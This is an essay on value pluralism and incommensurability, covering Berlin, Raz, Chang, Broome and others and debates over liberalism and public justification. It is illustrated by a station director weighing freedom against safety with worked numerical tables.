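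Isaiah Berlin is famous for defending liberty, but he did not rank it first. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he named security and peace among the goods that people need and must have whether they want them or not. He also thought the first public obligation was to avoid extremes of suffering. In a passage quoted in Maden (2023), *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*, he allowed that coercion may be justified if people's plight is desperate enough. But he objected to sacrificing people for a distant ideal. Beyond avoiding the worst, he recommended compromise and a "precarious equilibrium" between values, with no formula for finding it.

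Conflicts between values do not by themselves show that no ranking is correct. Rawls accepted that liberty can conflict with wealth, but still ranked them. A utilitarian with one ventilator and two patients cannot avoid a loss, but she may still know which patient to treat. Berlin therefore needed the further claim that conflicting values are incommensurable, but he did not make clear how much he meant by this. On a moderate reading, no formula ranks liberty and life in the abstract, but people can still judge sensibly between them in a particular case. On a radical reading, people cannot compare the two and must choose without a reason to prefer either. The moderate reading is easier to believe, but it allows that every particular case might have a right answer. To rule that out, a pluralist needs cases in which neither option is better.

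### Regret after the right choice

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker looked for evidence of plural values in how people feel about choices they got right. A woman who takes £20 when she could have had £10 has no reason to regret the ten, because the twenty will buy everything the ten would have bought and more. Suppose instead that the director rightly locks the station's door after a run of fatal accidents. The residents who loved walking on the ice lose something that the lives she saves do not replace. She can reasonably regret their loss without thinking she made a mistake.

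Stocker argued that monists cannot explain this regret. If freedom and survival mattered only as amounts of one ultimate value, the better option would contain everything the worse one offered, as the £20 does, and there would be nothing to regret. If they are different values, the worse option offered something the better one lacked.

Thomas Hurka has replied on the monist's behalf that regret doesn't require more than one value. Suppose an official can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five units to another. Even if pleasure is the only value and she rightly gives the ten, she can regret that the other person gets nothing. Similarly, a monist who values freedom and survival for the welfare they bring can regret losing the welfare that comes from freedom, even when she gains more welfare from safety.

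Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that this reply explains regret but not *moral* regret. For a monist about pleasure, what matters morally is how much pleasure there is, and no one's pleasure matters more because of whose it is. The official may feel sorry for the person who went without, but by her own theory there is no moral loss. Stocker and Williams would insist that there is. Mason also allows that people may confuse the two kinds of regret, in which case the monist has explained everything that needs explaining. This seems a fair defence, since a person can feel regret without knowing which kind it is.

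The argument from regret has a more serious limitation here. It assumes that the person chose the better option, so even if it succeeds, it supports only the claim that there are several ultimate values, which could still have a correct ranking. James Griffin made a related point about feeling that a loss is irreplaceable. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream may have no trouble choosing two scoops of it over one of chocolate, yet still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate.

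The difficulty of a moral dilemma does not show that its options are incommensurable. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Her options may be exactly equally bad rather than incommensurable. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. His options involve different values, but one may still have been better, since people also agonise over questions that have answers.

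### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example that provides a test. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. To find out whether they are equally good, imagine improving one of them slightly, say by raising the lawyer's pay. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
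2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical career.
5. Therefore, the two original careers are not equally good, and they are incommensurable.

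Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. The comparison must be of how good the careers are overall, because the lawyer may do better in a particular respect, such as financial security.

The same test applies to freedom and life. Suppose a resident finds neither Open nor Supervised better, and the director then reduces deaths under Supervised from 5 to 4 per 10,000 people a year. If the two regimes had been equally good, this improvement would make Supervised better. Many people in the resident's position would probably still find neither better.

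The argument's first and third premises are its weak points. A person who compares the careers notices that she cannot say that either is better, which is different from seeing that neither is better. Philosophers have explained her difficulty in four main ways, each with different consequences for the director.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz thought that careers in law and music are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. If a person may choose an option only when it is at least as good as every alternative, she cannot justify choosing either career. The economist Amartya Sen defended a weaker condition, on which she may choose any option that is not worse than any alternative. This condition allows her to choose either career, and Raz agreed that she has good reasons for each.

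Sen's condition makes more sense for the station, where some regime will be in force whatever the director does. If Open and Supervised are incomparable, the stricter condition would make both unjustifiable, and she could not avoid this problem by refusing to decide. Under Sen's weaker condition, she may adopt either, but she may not tell the residents who wanted the other that it was worse.

Raz also thought that refusing to compare certain things can be part of valuing them properly. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that people who are capable of such companionship do not regard it as having a price. He denies that they refuse because companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. A resident who refuses to say how much freedom a life is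 worth may have a similar attitude. Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined, and the objection has some force. A director also has to choose a regime even if residents are right to find the question offensive.

Chang thinks that Raz's careers are comparable, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every way they could compare. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is obviously less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to this last sculptor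 because he is more creative. Chang then claims that a small difference in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, each step back up the line preserves comparability, and Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

This chaining argument looks like the puzzle about the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. A series of small changes may likewise make comparable things incomparable, even if no single change seems to. Chang's conclusion could still be true, but the line of sculptors does not prove it.

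Griffin and Derek Parfit suggested a similar idea, which they called rough equality. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a prize. The first poet and the novelist are roughly equal, and the second poet can be slightly better than the first without being better than the novelist. Parfit held that such comparisons would remain imprecise even if people knew all the facts.

If Open and Supervised are on a par, the director has compared them successfully and may adopt either. She would have the same options under Raz's view combined with Sen's condition. But Chang rejects Sen's condition. Chang thinks a choice between truly incomparable options cannot be objectively rational, so it matters a good deal to her that Open and Supervised are on a par rather than incomparable.

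### Vagueness, ignorance and the denial of incommensurability

John Broome explains Raz's example as a case of vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and for some in between it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we count their hairs. "Better" may be vague in the same way. If so, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one, and a small rise in pay need not change this. The first and third premises of the small improvement argument would then not be true, so the argument would not establish its conclusion.

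Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument depends on what he called the collapsing principle, which in its simplest form says that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Imagine a row of legal careers that rises gradually from one clearly worse than the musical career to one clearly better. Suppose those in the middle are incommensurable with the musical career. The upper edge of this middle zone is presumably blurred. For some career at the edge, then, it is false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is better. By the collapsing principle, the legal career is better, which contradicts the claim that this is neither true nor false. A zone of incommensurability would therefore need sharp edges, which are hard to believe in, so Broome concluded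 that the whole zone is vague.

Critics, including Erik Carlson and Johan Gustafsson, have produced counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about a conclusion that rests on it. A simpler argument for vagueness does not need the principle. Everybody accepts that many words are vague, and if vagueness explains Raz's careers, philosophers have less reason to also believe in incomparability or a fourth relation.

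If Broome is right, Open is better than Supervised, worse than it, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. More research into accidents would not help the director settle this, just as counting a man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald when he is a borderline case. It may also be indeterminate which regime she is justified in adopting.

A defender of one complete ranking can offer the more familiar explanation that people do not know enough. One career may be better, even though the person choosing cannot tell which. This also explains why the small improvement has so little effect. If she thinks that music might turn out much better or much worse than law, a slightly larger salary is unlikely to settle her doubts. Ignorance has different practical consequences from vagueness, because it would give the director reason to find out more, or to prefer the regime that she can most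 easily reverse if she is wrong.

Ignorance surely explains why many choices are hard, including most career choices, but it is less convincing as an explanation of every hard choice. A resident could know the exact death rates, have walked on the ice a hundred times, and still be unable to say which regime is better. Anyone who insists that he is ignorant would have to say that there is a precise fact about how much an outing is worth in lives, and that he cannot detect it.

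In 2023 the philosophers Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argued that incommensurability is impossible because of the way comparative language works. One version of this kind of argument treats it as a logical truth that, of any two things that can be better or worse, one is at least as good as the other. The same would hold for "taller" and "more creative". It would then be a contradiction to say that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, and only vagueness or ignorance could explain Raz's example. This would be an important result about value, but the director would learn only that one of the two regimes is at least as good as the other, not which one.

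### What an incomplete ranking excludes

Someone who denies that there is one correct exchange rate can still hold that some rates are mistaken. Suppose that every rate from *k* = 0.1 to *k* = 0.5 is admissible, meaning that a person who weighs freedom against deaths at that rate makes no mistake, and that all other rates are mistaken. One regime is then better than another if it scores higher at every admissible rate. If it scores higher at some and lower at others, the two are unranked. In the station example, each regime's score is its freedom minus *k* times its deaths, which gives the following comparisons.

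| Comparison | Difference in score | At *k* = 0.1 | At *k* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised minus Confined | 4 − 4*k* | 3.6 | 2 | Supervised is better |
| Open minus Supervised | 3 − 15*k* | 1.5 | −4.5 | Unranked |
| Open minus Confined | 7 − 19*k* | 5.1 | −2.5 | Unranked |

Each difference changes steadily as *k* rises, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. Supervised is better than Confined at every admissible rate, so the director should not adopt Confined while Supervised is available. She may adopt either Supervised or Open. But Confined is not worse than Open, so if all the guides left and Supervised became impossible, she could permissibly adopt Confined.

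The example also follows the pattern in Raz's argument. If deaths under Supervised fall from 5 to 4, its score rises at every admissible rate, but the two regimes remain unranked because Supervised scores 5.6 against 7 for Open at *k* = 0.1 and 4 against −1 at *k* = 0.5. A large enough improvement would rank Supervised above Open. If Supervised offered more than 7.5 points of freedom instead of 6, with 5 deaths as before, it would score higher than Open at every admissible rate.

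Economists can represent such a ranking with a set of utility functions, one for each admissible *k*, because a single function would rank every pair of options. One option is better than another only if every function gives it a higher number. The ranking is still consistent, because if one regime beats a second on every function, and the second beats a third on every function, the first also beats the third on every function.

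Philosophers who disagree about Raz's example of the careers can all use this set of functions, but they will interpret it differently. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity suggests that each function stands for preferences that a rational person may have. In his view, one thing is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and two things are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. For Broome, each function could stand for one acceptable way of making the word "better" precise. Someone who blames ignorance would say that one function is correct but nobody knows which.

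How many options the ranking rules out depends on how wide the range of admissible rates is. If the range extends up to *k* = 2, Confined scores 0 and Supervised scores −4 at that rate, so the director may lock the door after all. If every positive rate is admissible, one regime is worse than another only if it does worse on freedom or deaths and no better on the other. None of the three regimes meets that test, so a radical pluralist who admits every positive rate can give the director no guidance.

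A moderate pluralist can give a resident some latitude in how she trades freedom against safety, but he then has to explain why a rate of 0.5 is acceptable and 0.6 is not. Setting a threshold below which safety comes first raises much the same difficulty. He can reasonably answer that the range of acceptable rates has blurred ends. Even a blurred range would exclude a rate of 400, at which she would give up nearly all her freedom to avoid a tiny risk.

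### Sequences of choices

If either of two unranked options may be chosen, a series of permissible choices can leave people worse off. Suppose the station begins under Open and the director switches to a slightly worse version of Supervised, with 5.5 points of freedom instead of 6. This version scores lower than Open at *k* = 0.1 (5 against 7) and higher at *k* = 0.5 (3 against −1), so the switch is permissible. A year later she switches to a slightly worse version of Open, with 8.5 points of freedom instead of 9. These two options are also unranked, so this switch is permissible too. The residents now have half a point less freedom than they started with and the same number of deaths, so they are worse off at every admissible rate, even though she never chose an option that was worse than the one she had.

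Broome answers that someone who chooses one option over another also rejects anything worse than the option she gave up. When the director gave up Open, she implicitly rejected every inferior version of it. She may change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier decision, and someone who does that can end up worse off without being irrational.

Chang answers that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing herself to it. A woman who commits herself to music has a reason to stay with it that she did not have before. This seems right for a career, which usually goes better if the person sticks to it. It is less clear that a director can create reasons for the residents by committing herself to a regime.

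Caspar Hare raised a different problem, about risk. Suppose the director has two sealed envelopes, one ordering Open and the other Supervised, and she has no idea which is which. The left envelope also contains a device that would save a few lives under either regime. It seems obvious that she should take the left one. But if it contains Open, she gets Open with the device, which is not better than Supervised without it, because the improvement is too small. If it contains Supervised, she gets Supervised with the device, which is not better than Open without it, for the same reason. So whatever the envelopes contain, the left one does not give her a better regime than the right one would have.

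Hare thinks she should take the left envelope anyway. Each envelope is equally likely to contain either regime, but only the left one adds the device, so every utility function in the set gives it a higher expected score. A pluralist can accept this advice and still deny that there is a correct ranking of Open and Supervised.

### Whether pluralism is relativism under another name

The political philosopher Leo Strauss and the classicist Arnaldo Momigliano thought that Berlin's pluralism amounted to relativism. The charge is most serious when it concerns the ranking of values. Suppose that one society locks its doors and another leaves them open, and that both weigh freedom against life at an admissible rate. Berlin has to say that neither society is mistaken. He cannot justify either choice by appeal to a higher value, because he thinks there is none. He also thought that people usually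 settle such conflicts by drawing on commitments partly shaped by their culture. What is right in each society then seems to depend on its outlook, as relativists claim.

Near the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin quotes with approval a writer who thought that civilised people realise the "relative validity" of their convictions and still stand by them unflinchingly. This gives Berlin's critics some support, because it is not obvious why anyone should stand unflinchingly by a conviction that is no better than its rivals.

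In his replies, Berlin compared relativism to a difference in taste. One person likes white coffee and another likes black, neither can understand the other, and there is nothing more to say. A relativist would say the same about human sacrifice. Pluralists, according to Berlin, think that people can understand one another's values even when they do not share them. The coffee example is a poor way to draw this distinction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who drinks white coffee can easily understand that another person likes it black. Berlin may have wanted a stronger kind of understanding, in which a person feels the appeal of the other's values herself. For example, a devoted father might feel the appeal of the painter Gauguin's choice to put his art before his family, and still put his own family first.

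Berlin's more promising reply appeals to a common human horizon, which includes every way of living that people can make sense of as human, whether or not they approve of it, and excludes behaviour that nobody can make sense of. As examples of such behaviour, Berlin imagined people who worship wood simply because it is wood, or who stick pins into others because they enjoy piercing resilient surfaces and do not care about the pain. But the horizon does not exclude everything he needs it to exclude, because a great deal of cruelty is intelligible, including a tyrant's wish to dominate his subjects, which most people understand.

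He therefore also needed a core of shared moral values, which he based on human nature. This led him to expect people to agree that slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers were wrong. He conceded that only a minority of people in history had treated liberty as a supreme ideal, but he thought it was a real value for everybody because human beings need some freedom to choose. On this view, a society that placed no value on liberty would be making a mistake, a claim that a relativist about values could not make.

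This is a good answer to the charge that Berlin had to accept any value that any culture holds, but it depends heavily on his being right about human nature. He offered no complete account of human nature, and widespread agreement is only limited evidence that a value is correct. The answer also depends on which of his accounts of objectivity he uses. If values are objective only because people hold them, people who value domination have an objective value too. To avoid this, he has to say that people need liberty in a way that they do not need to dominate others.

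The reply is much weaker when applied to rankings. Human nature may explain why people need both freedom and safety, and why a director would wrong the residents by caging them to prevent a negligible risk, but it is unlikely to show whether *k* should be 0.1 or 0.5. Within the admissible range, Berlin's position is close to David Wong's relativism, which also allows several true moralities within limits set by human nature, so critics who call Berlin a relativist in this restricted sense are at least partly right.

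Two differences remain between relativism and Berlin's pluralism. First, a relativist can deny that two societies conflict by saying that each has its own values. Berlin thought that freedom and life are values in both, so the society that locks its doors loses something valuable even if few of its members miss it. Second, the two views treat dissenters differently. Suppose most people at the station put safety well ahead of freedom, and one resident thinks the door should be open. If morality is relative to a society's outlook, she is mistaken about what is right there. For Berlin she need not be, because a rate of trading freedom against safety that is admissible for one person is admissible for anybody, however many of her neighbours weigh things differently.

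## The case against enforcing a ranking on those who reasonably reject it

Some philosophers argue from pluralism that the director may not overrule a resident who weighs freedom and safety differently from her neighbours. If no ranking is uniquely correct, they say, the resident need not be mistaken, and the state has no grounds for imposing one ranking on her. Others reach the same conclusion from reasonable disagreement, meaning disagreement that persists among informed people who reason competently and in good faith. They take no position on whether one ranking is correct. The difference matters to a director who is sure that her own ranking is right, because she would have to give up that belief to accept the argument from pluralism. If the argument from disagreement succeeds, she may not enforce her ranking even if she still believes it is right.

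### From plural values to liberty

Berlin linked pluralism to liberty through the importance of choice. Because ultimate values conflict, people have to choose between them. These choices shape their whole lives, so people care about making them for themselves. Berlin also thought that making such choices is central to being a moral agent. Where the conflicting values are all genuine, there may be no wrong choice, so the usual excuse for taking a choice away from someone, that she would choose wrongly, may not apply.

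The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the claim about moral agency does not follow from pluralism, and that Berlin drew it from his own individualism. A pluralist could instead believe that people live best when their elders settle such questions for them. There are also reasons for coercion besides the fear of wrong choices. A director might lock the door because rescue parties risk their lives, or because the station needs a single policy and she has to pick one.

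The political theorist George Crowder argued in 1994 that nothing about liberty follows from pluralism. He examined several values that might connect pluralism to liberalism, including freedom of choice, diversity and personal autonomy. A pluralist who accepts any of these still regards it as one value among many, so she can always ask why she should not choose the illiberal option.

In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), Berlin and Bernard Williams replied that Crowder had confused two claims. They accepted the first, that reason does not require one value to prevail over another in every case. They rejected the second, that nothing reasonable can be said about which should prevail in a particular case. Crowder himself later gave the example of a trial judge, who should put justice before loyalty, and a parent watching her child play football, who may put loyalty first. Similarly, a pluralist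 can have better reasons for protecting freedom in some setting than her opponents have for restricting it, even though freedom is only one value among others. Anyone can ask why we should not choose the illiberal option, and Crowder had not shown that pluralists find this question especially hard to answer.

This reply shows that a pluralist can consistently be a liberal, but not that she must be one. Berlin and Williams thought that discussing concrete social and historical realities would be more illuminating than debating logical possibilities. A pluralist director could follow that advice by studying the station's accidents and past quarrels, and reasonably conclude that the door should stay locked.

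Crowder later changed his mind and became one of the main defenders of the inference he had attacked. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, combines three arguments. The first appeals to universal values, though he concedes that these are too general to support liberalism on their own, since a society can forbid slavery and arbitrary killing without being liberal. The second is historical. Following the political scientist Christian Welzel, he argues that science and industry gave freedom a new value, because people who can easily meet their material needs start to put freedom ahead of security. The third is that pluralists should take the whole range of human values seriously, and so should support institutions that let people pursue as many of them as possible. He thinks liberal institutions do this best, and that people who must choose among so many values need the autonomy to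 think for themselves.

The argument from the range of values is distinctively pluralist, and a summary of Crowder's *The Problem of Value Pluralism* calls it the most fruitful approach. But someone can take the value of monastic life seriously without thinking that every town needs a monastery. Liberal societies also lose some values, such as the unity of a community whose shared faith nobody questions. Even at the station, Open allows adventure but not the comfort of knowing that everybody will be home for dinner. A world of several very different illiberal societies might contain a wider range of values than a world of similar liberal ones.

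Crowder's *Isaiah Berlin in the Twenty-First Century* (2025) still defends a liberal pluralism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that pluralism justifies liberalism only under the historical conditions of modernity. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but much of the support for liberty then comes from facts about modern life.

### Galston's presumption and the missing premise

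In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, Galston argues for a presumption in favour of what he calls expressive liberty, the freedom of people and groups to live by their own sense of what gives life meaning. He holds that a state bears the burden of proof whenever it restricts this freedom. The state can often meet that burden, for example when it protects people's rights or keeps the peace between groups.

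Leslie Green, reviewing Galston's *Liberal Pluralism*, explains that under the presumption people can appeal to pluralism to defend a narrow or unfree life they have chosen for themselves, but not to force others into it or to stop members who have lost the faith from leaving. The cautious residents may therefore stay indoors all year, but they need a further argument to justify keeping their neighbours indoors.

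Green thinks this argument is important but doubts that pluralism adds much to it. Even a utilitarian can accept a presumption against coercion, and Mill argued this way for tolerating Mormon polygamy. Galston also says that parents understand their children better than officials do. If true, this supports parental authority whether there are many ultimate values or only one.

The American philosopher Robert Talisse makes the more basic objection that pluralism is a claim about what values are like, and no conclusion about how governments should treat people follows from it. Boutland (2017), in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, lists Talisse with John Gray and Matthew Moore among the critics who think that trying to link pluralism and liberalism inevitably leads to contradiction. If liberty and competing values are incommensurable, why should liberty get the benefit of the doubt? The charge of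 contradiction seems too strong, because a presumption in favor of liberty is not a fixed ranking if other values can override it. But Talisse is right that the presumption needs support from something other than pluralism. Arneson makes the same complaint in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*.

Written out for the station, the inference needs a second premise:

1. Neither Open nor Supervised is better than the other.
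2. An authority may restrict people's choices only if it has a positive reason to do so, and the fact that the restriction leaves things no worse is not such a reason.
3. Therefore, unless the director has some other reason, she may not impose Supervised on residents who want Open.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is the only one about authority. A Catholic or a utilitarian could accept it too. Pluralism helps by preventing the director from saying that she is saving the residents from a mistake, but only for residents whose exchange rates are admissible. If the admissible rates run from 0.1 to 0.5, a resident with a *k* of 0.01 is wrong, and pluralism does not protect him.

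A state that justifies its laws by appeal to pluralism is also in an awkward position. An official who tells a devout believer that no ranking of values is correct contradicts the believer's religion and takes sides in a dispute that philosophers have not settled. Larmore argues that liberals should not base liberalism on pluralism, because reasonable people disagree about pluralism too.

### Rawls and Larmore on reasonable disagreement

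In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked why people who argue carefully and in good faith still disagree about how to live. He called the causes the burdens of judgment, and listed six:

- The evidence is often complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently.
- Many concepts are vague, so people must interpret them in hard cases.
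- People assess evidence and weigh values in the light of their whole experience, and their experiences differ.
- There are often considerations of different kinds on both sides of a question, which makes an overall judgment difficult.
- No society can make room for every value, so people have to select among them.

A resident whose sister died on the ice and another who grew up among mountaineers may accept the same accident records but disagree about the door. Neither has to be stupid or selfish to do so, even if the question has a correct answer.

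Rawls thought that these disagreements limit what a state may do. Political power is always coercive, and in a democracy it belongs to free and equal citizens. By his principle of legitimacy, they use it properly only under a constitution whose essentials they could all reasonably be expected to endorse. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, offer others fair terms and keep to them if the others do the same. They also recognise the burdens of judgment and will not use the state to repress other reasonable views. The director doesn't help her case by adding that her ranking is true, since everybody thinks that about their own, and to those who disagree she will seem to be enforcing it because it is hers.

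The burdens of judgment explain why people disagree, but not why disagreement should restrain anyone. For that, the argument needs a premise about authority, as the argument from pluralism did. Larmore's premise is that people owe one another respect as beings who can think and act for reasons. A director who relies on a threat alone uses the residents' fear and treats their capacity to reason as irrelevant. To respect them, she must be able to justify the rule from a point of view they can share. Larmore presents this duty of respect as a moral truth on which political liberalism depends, not as a principle that is valid only because people accept it.

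Rawls also wanted to show that a diverse society could remain stable. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because faith must be free, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls contrasted this with sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who each thought a ruler should uphold the true religion. If they tolerated each other only because neither could win, either side would stop once it became strong enough.

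These ideas protect the residents more against other people's religions and philosophies than against other people's exchange rates between values. Rawls applied his principle mainly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, and a permit system for outings is probably neither. He also allowed officials to act on any reasonable balance of values that citizens share, such as freedom and safety. If a *k* of 2 is a reasonable weight, and if confinement does not violate a basic liberty, a director could adopt Confined without breaking Rawls's rules, even though many residents would weigh the same values differently. She could not, however, justify locking the door by her church's teaching that bodily life comes first.

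### Gaus's test

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus gave each dissenter much more power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle behind views like his: a coercive law is justified if and only if each member of the public subject to it has sufficient reason to endorse it. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason must be the same for everyone.

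Consensus theorists, such as Jonathan Quong, think citizens should justify laws by reasons they can all share. Gaus came to prefer convergence, on which people may accept a law for different reasons. One resident might accept Supervised because his religion tells him to guard his life, and another because she enjoys the guide's company. Many convergence theorists require that other residents can see why a reason counts as one for the person who holds it, even if they don't share it. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* describes convergence as a minority position.

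Gaus addressed the concern that hardly any law could pass if people may reject laws for so many different reasons. He argued that a person should compare a proposed rule with having no rule on the matter, not with the rule she would like best. Almost everyone, for example, prefers a second-best rule of the road to none. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he therefore treats a rule as eligible only if every member of the public has reason to prefer it to no rule at all.

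Suppose that with no rule about the door, the station has 7 points of freedom and 30 deaths per 10,000 people a year. Deaths are higher than under Open because nobody records who is outside. Freedom is lower because nobody organises the suits or the airlock, so residents get in one another's way. Each resident scores this state, like the three regimes, as freedom minus *k* times deaths.

| Resident | No rule | Confined | Supervised | Open | Accepts |
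|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 7 | Supervised and Open |
| *k* = 0.5 | −8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1 | All three |
| *k* = 2 | −53 | 0 | −4 | −31 | All three |

Confined fails because the resident with *k* = 0.1 would be better off, by his own standards, with no rule. The resident with *k* = 2 likes Confined best, but she has reason to accept even Open, since an orderly open door is much safer than chaos.

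Supervised and Open both pass, and comparing each with having no rule does not decide between them. Gaus thought people could settle such matters without anyone designing the result, by adjusting to one another until they share a practice. If most residents habitually go out with a guide, the others may have reason to do the same. Once they do, the residents have a rule that each can accept, though it is not everyone's favourite.

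Gaus did not let people reject a rule through ignorance. Suppose the resident with *k* = 0.1 wrongly believes that having no rule would cause only 5 deaths. He would then score having no rule at 6.5 and reject Supervised, which he scores at 5.5. Gaus would ask what he has reason to accept given adequate information and reasoning, and with the correct figure he accepts Supervised. But if the director also "corrects" his *k* to 2 so that he accepts Confined, she has imposed her own ranking on him. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objects that it is patronising to coerce someone on the basis of what an idealised version of him would accept. The objection is serious when she corrects his values, but less so when she corrects an accident figure.

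### The veto and the baseline

On these numbers, the resident who cares least about safety has a veto. Confined beats having no rule only if 2 − *k* is greater than 7 − 30*k*, so anyone with a *k* below about 0.17 will reject it. Anyone with a *k* below 0.04 will also reject Supervised. If one resident in a hundred has a *k* of 0.02, he will reject Supervised because he scores it at 5.9 and having no rule at 6.4. That leaves only Open, even if the other ninety-nine would gladly accept a guide.

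A different idea of freedom can have the same effect. If the resident with *k* = 0.1 gave Supervised only 3 points for freedom, because he would need permission to go out, he would score it at 2.5, below the 4 he gives to having no rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most powerful objection to public justification is that too many reasons can defeat a law. Defenders can answer that only reasonable people have a veto, and that a *k* of 0.02 is unreasonable. But they then have to set a range of reasonable rates, and people will disagree about its limits.

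Who holds the veto depends on what would happen without a rule, so it is not always the least cautious resident. Suppose the airlock needs a crew, and nobody can go outside unless a rule organises one. Having no rule now means 1 point of freedom and 1 death per 10,000. The resident with *k* = 2 scores that at −1, so she accepts Confined, which she scores at 0, but rejects Supervised and Open. The other two also accept Confined, so it is now the only regime that passes, although nobody's values have changed.

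Many defenders of public justification also accept a presumption in favour of liberty, under which people must justify interfering with others but need not justify wanting to be left alone. The presumption explains why these defenders compare a coercive rule with its absence. It does not establish how free or dangerous life would be without the rule, which on the station depends partly on how the airlock works.

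Much also depends on how the director groups her rules. If she offers the heating, the food supply and the locked door as one package, the resident with *k* = 0.1 will probably accept it, because without any rules he might freeze. She could get him to accept almost any restriction by bundling it with enough necessities. Gaus tried to prevent this by assessing laws separately unless they strongly affect one another. A smoking ban and a corn subsidy, for example, have little effect on each other, so they would be assessed separately. The locked door and the heating are harder to separate, because every outing lets in the cold.

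### The case for acting on the truth

Perfectionists think that governments should help people to lead good lives, and may rely on true beliefs about which lives are good. They can ask why it should matter so much that some people reject a ranking if it is correct. Courts make people pay taxes even when those people have studied the law carefully and sincerely concluded that they owe nothing. Declining to enforce a correct ranking can also lead to deaths. On the station's figures, Supervised causes four more deaths per 10,000 people a year than Confined. A director who knows that life comes first, but adopts Supervised out of respect for dissenters, lets those people die for the sake of views she knows are mistaken.

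Raz, a pluralist and a perfectionist, criticised Rawls for "epistemic abstinence", the refusal to claim that a political theory is true. In a 1990 essay, he argued that anyone who recommends principles as principles of justice is claiming that they are just. Appealing to stability or consensus does not avoid this, because anyone who recommends stability or consensus must think it is truly worth having. A stable consensus in favour of persecuting a minority, for example, would not be worth having.

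This is a good criticism of a theory that claims no truth at all, but Larmore can accept most of it. He asserts that people owe one another respect, and asks officials to hold back only their more disputed beliefs about how to live. So he and a perfectionist disagree about whether respect requires that much restraint.

Perfectionists need not favor coercion. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, so a government may encourage good options and discourage worthless ones. But he opposed coercing people to prevent immoral conduct that harms nobody. Prison takes away nearly all of a person's options, good and bad, and even a threat subjects her to another's will. A director who agreed with Raz might pay for guides and better suits, and tell the residents that walking alone in a blizzard is foolish, but leave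 the door unlocked.

Raz's theory of authority is also narrower than a general right to enforce the truth. He held that one person normally has authority over another if the second person would act better on the reasons he already has by obeying than by relying on his own judgment. A director with good weather instruments may meet this condition when she closes the door before a storm, but the instruments don't make her a better judge of how much a walk on the ice is worth to someone else.

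### Disagreement about justice

According to the asymmetry objection, Rawls and Quong treat disagreement about justice differently from disagreement about the good life without a good reason. The burdens of judgment affect beliefs about both. If a state may not impose a disputed view of the good, it is unclear why it may impose a disputed view of justice.

Quong replies that disputes about justice and disputes about the good life usually have different structures. When reasonable citizens disagree about justice, their disagreement is what he calls justificatory: they share some basic premises, such as the freedom and equality of citizens, but disagree about what follows from them. A believer and an atheist who disagree about the good life may share no relevant premise, which makes their disagreement foundational. The losers of a justificatory dispute can at least see the winners' reasons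 as reasons, but if the state enforced one side of a foundational dispute, it would coerce the losers on grounds they have no reason to accept.

The distinction is useful, but it does not neatly separate justice from the good life. Two climbers who disagree about the good life can agree that a mountain is worth climbing and differ only about how much danger it is worth. A libertarian and a socialist may share very little when they argue about justice in property. Quong can reply that people who reject the basic premises of liberalism are not reasonable in his sense, but this reply succeeds partly because he defines the reasonable public as people who accept those premises.

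If the station's residents all value both freedom and survival and disagree only about *k*, then on his reply their disagreement is justificatory and gives the director no special reason to hold back. Convergence theorists such as Gaus more readily accept that people disagree reasonably about justice too. They avoid the asymmetry, but they must let objections based on justice defeat laws as well.

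### Whether public justification is an imposed ranking

The philosopher Steven Wall and others have argued that the principle of public justification defeats itself. If a coercive law needs the reasonable acceptance of everyone subject to it, the principle that sets this requirement presumably does too. But many reasonable people, including perfectionists, reject that principle.

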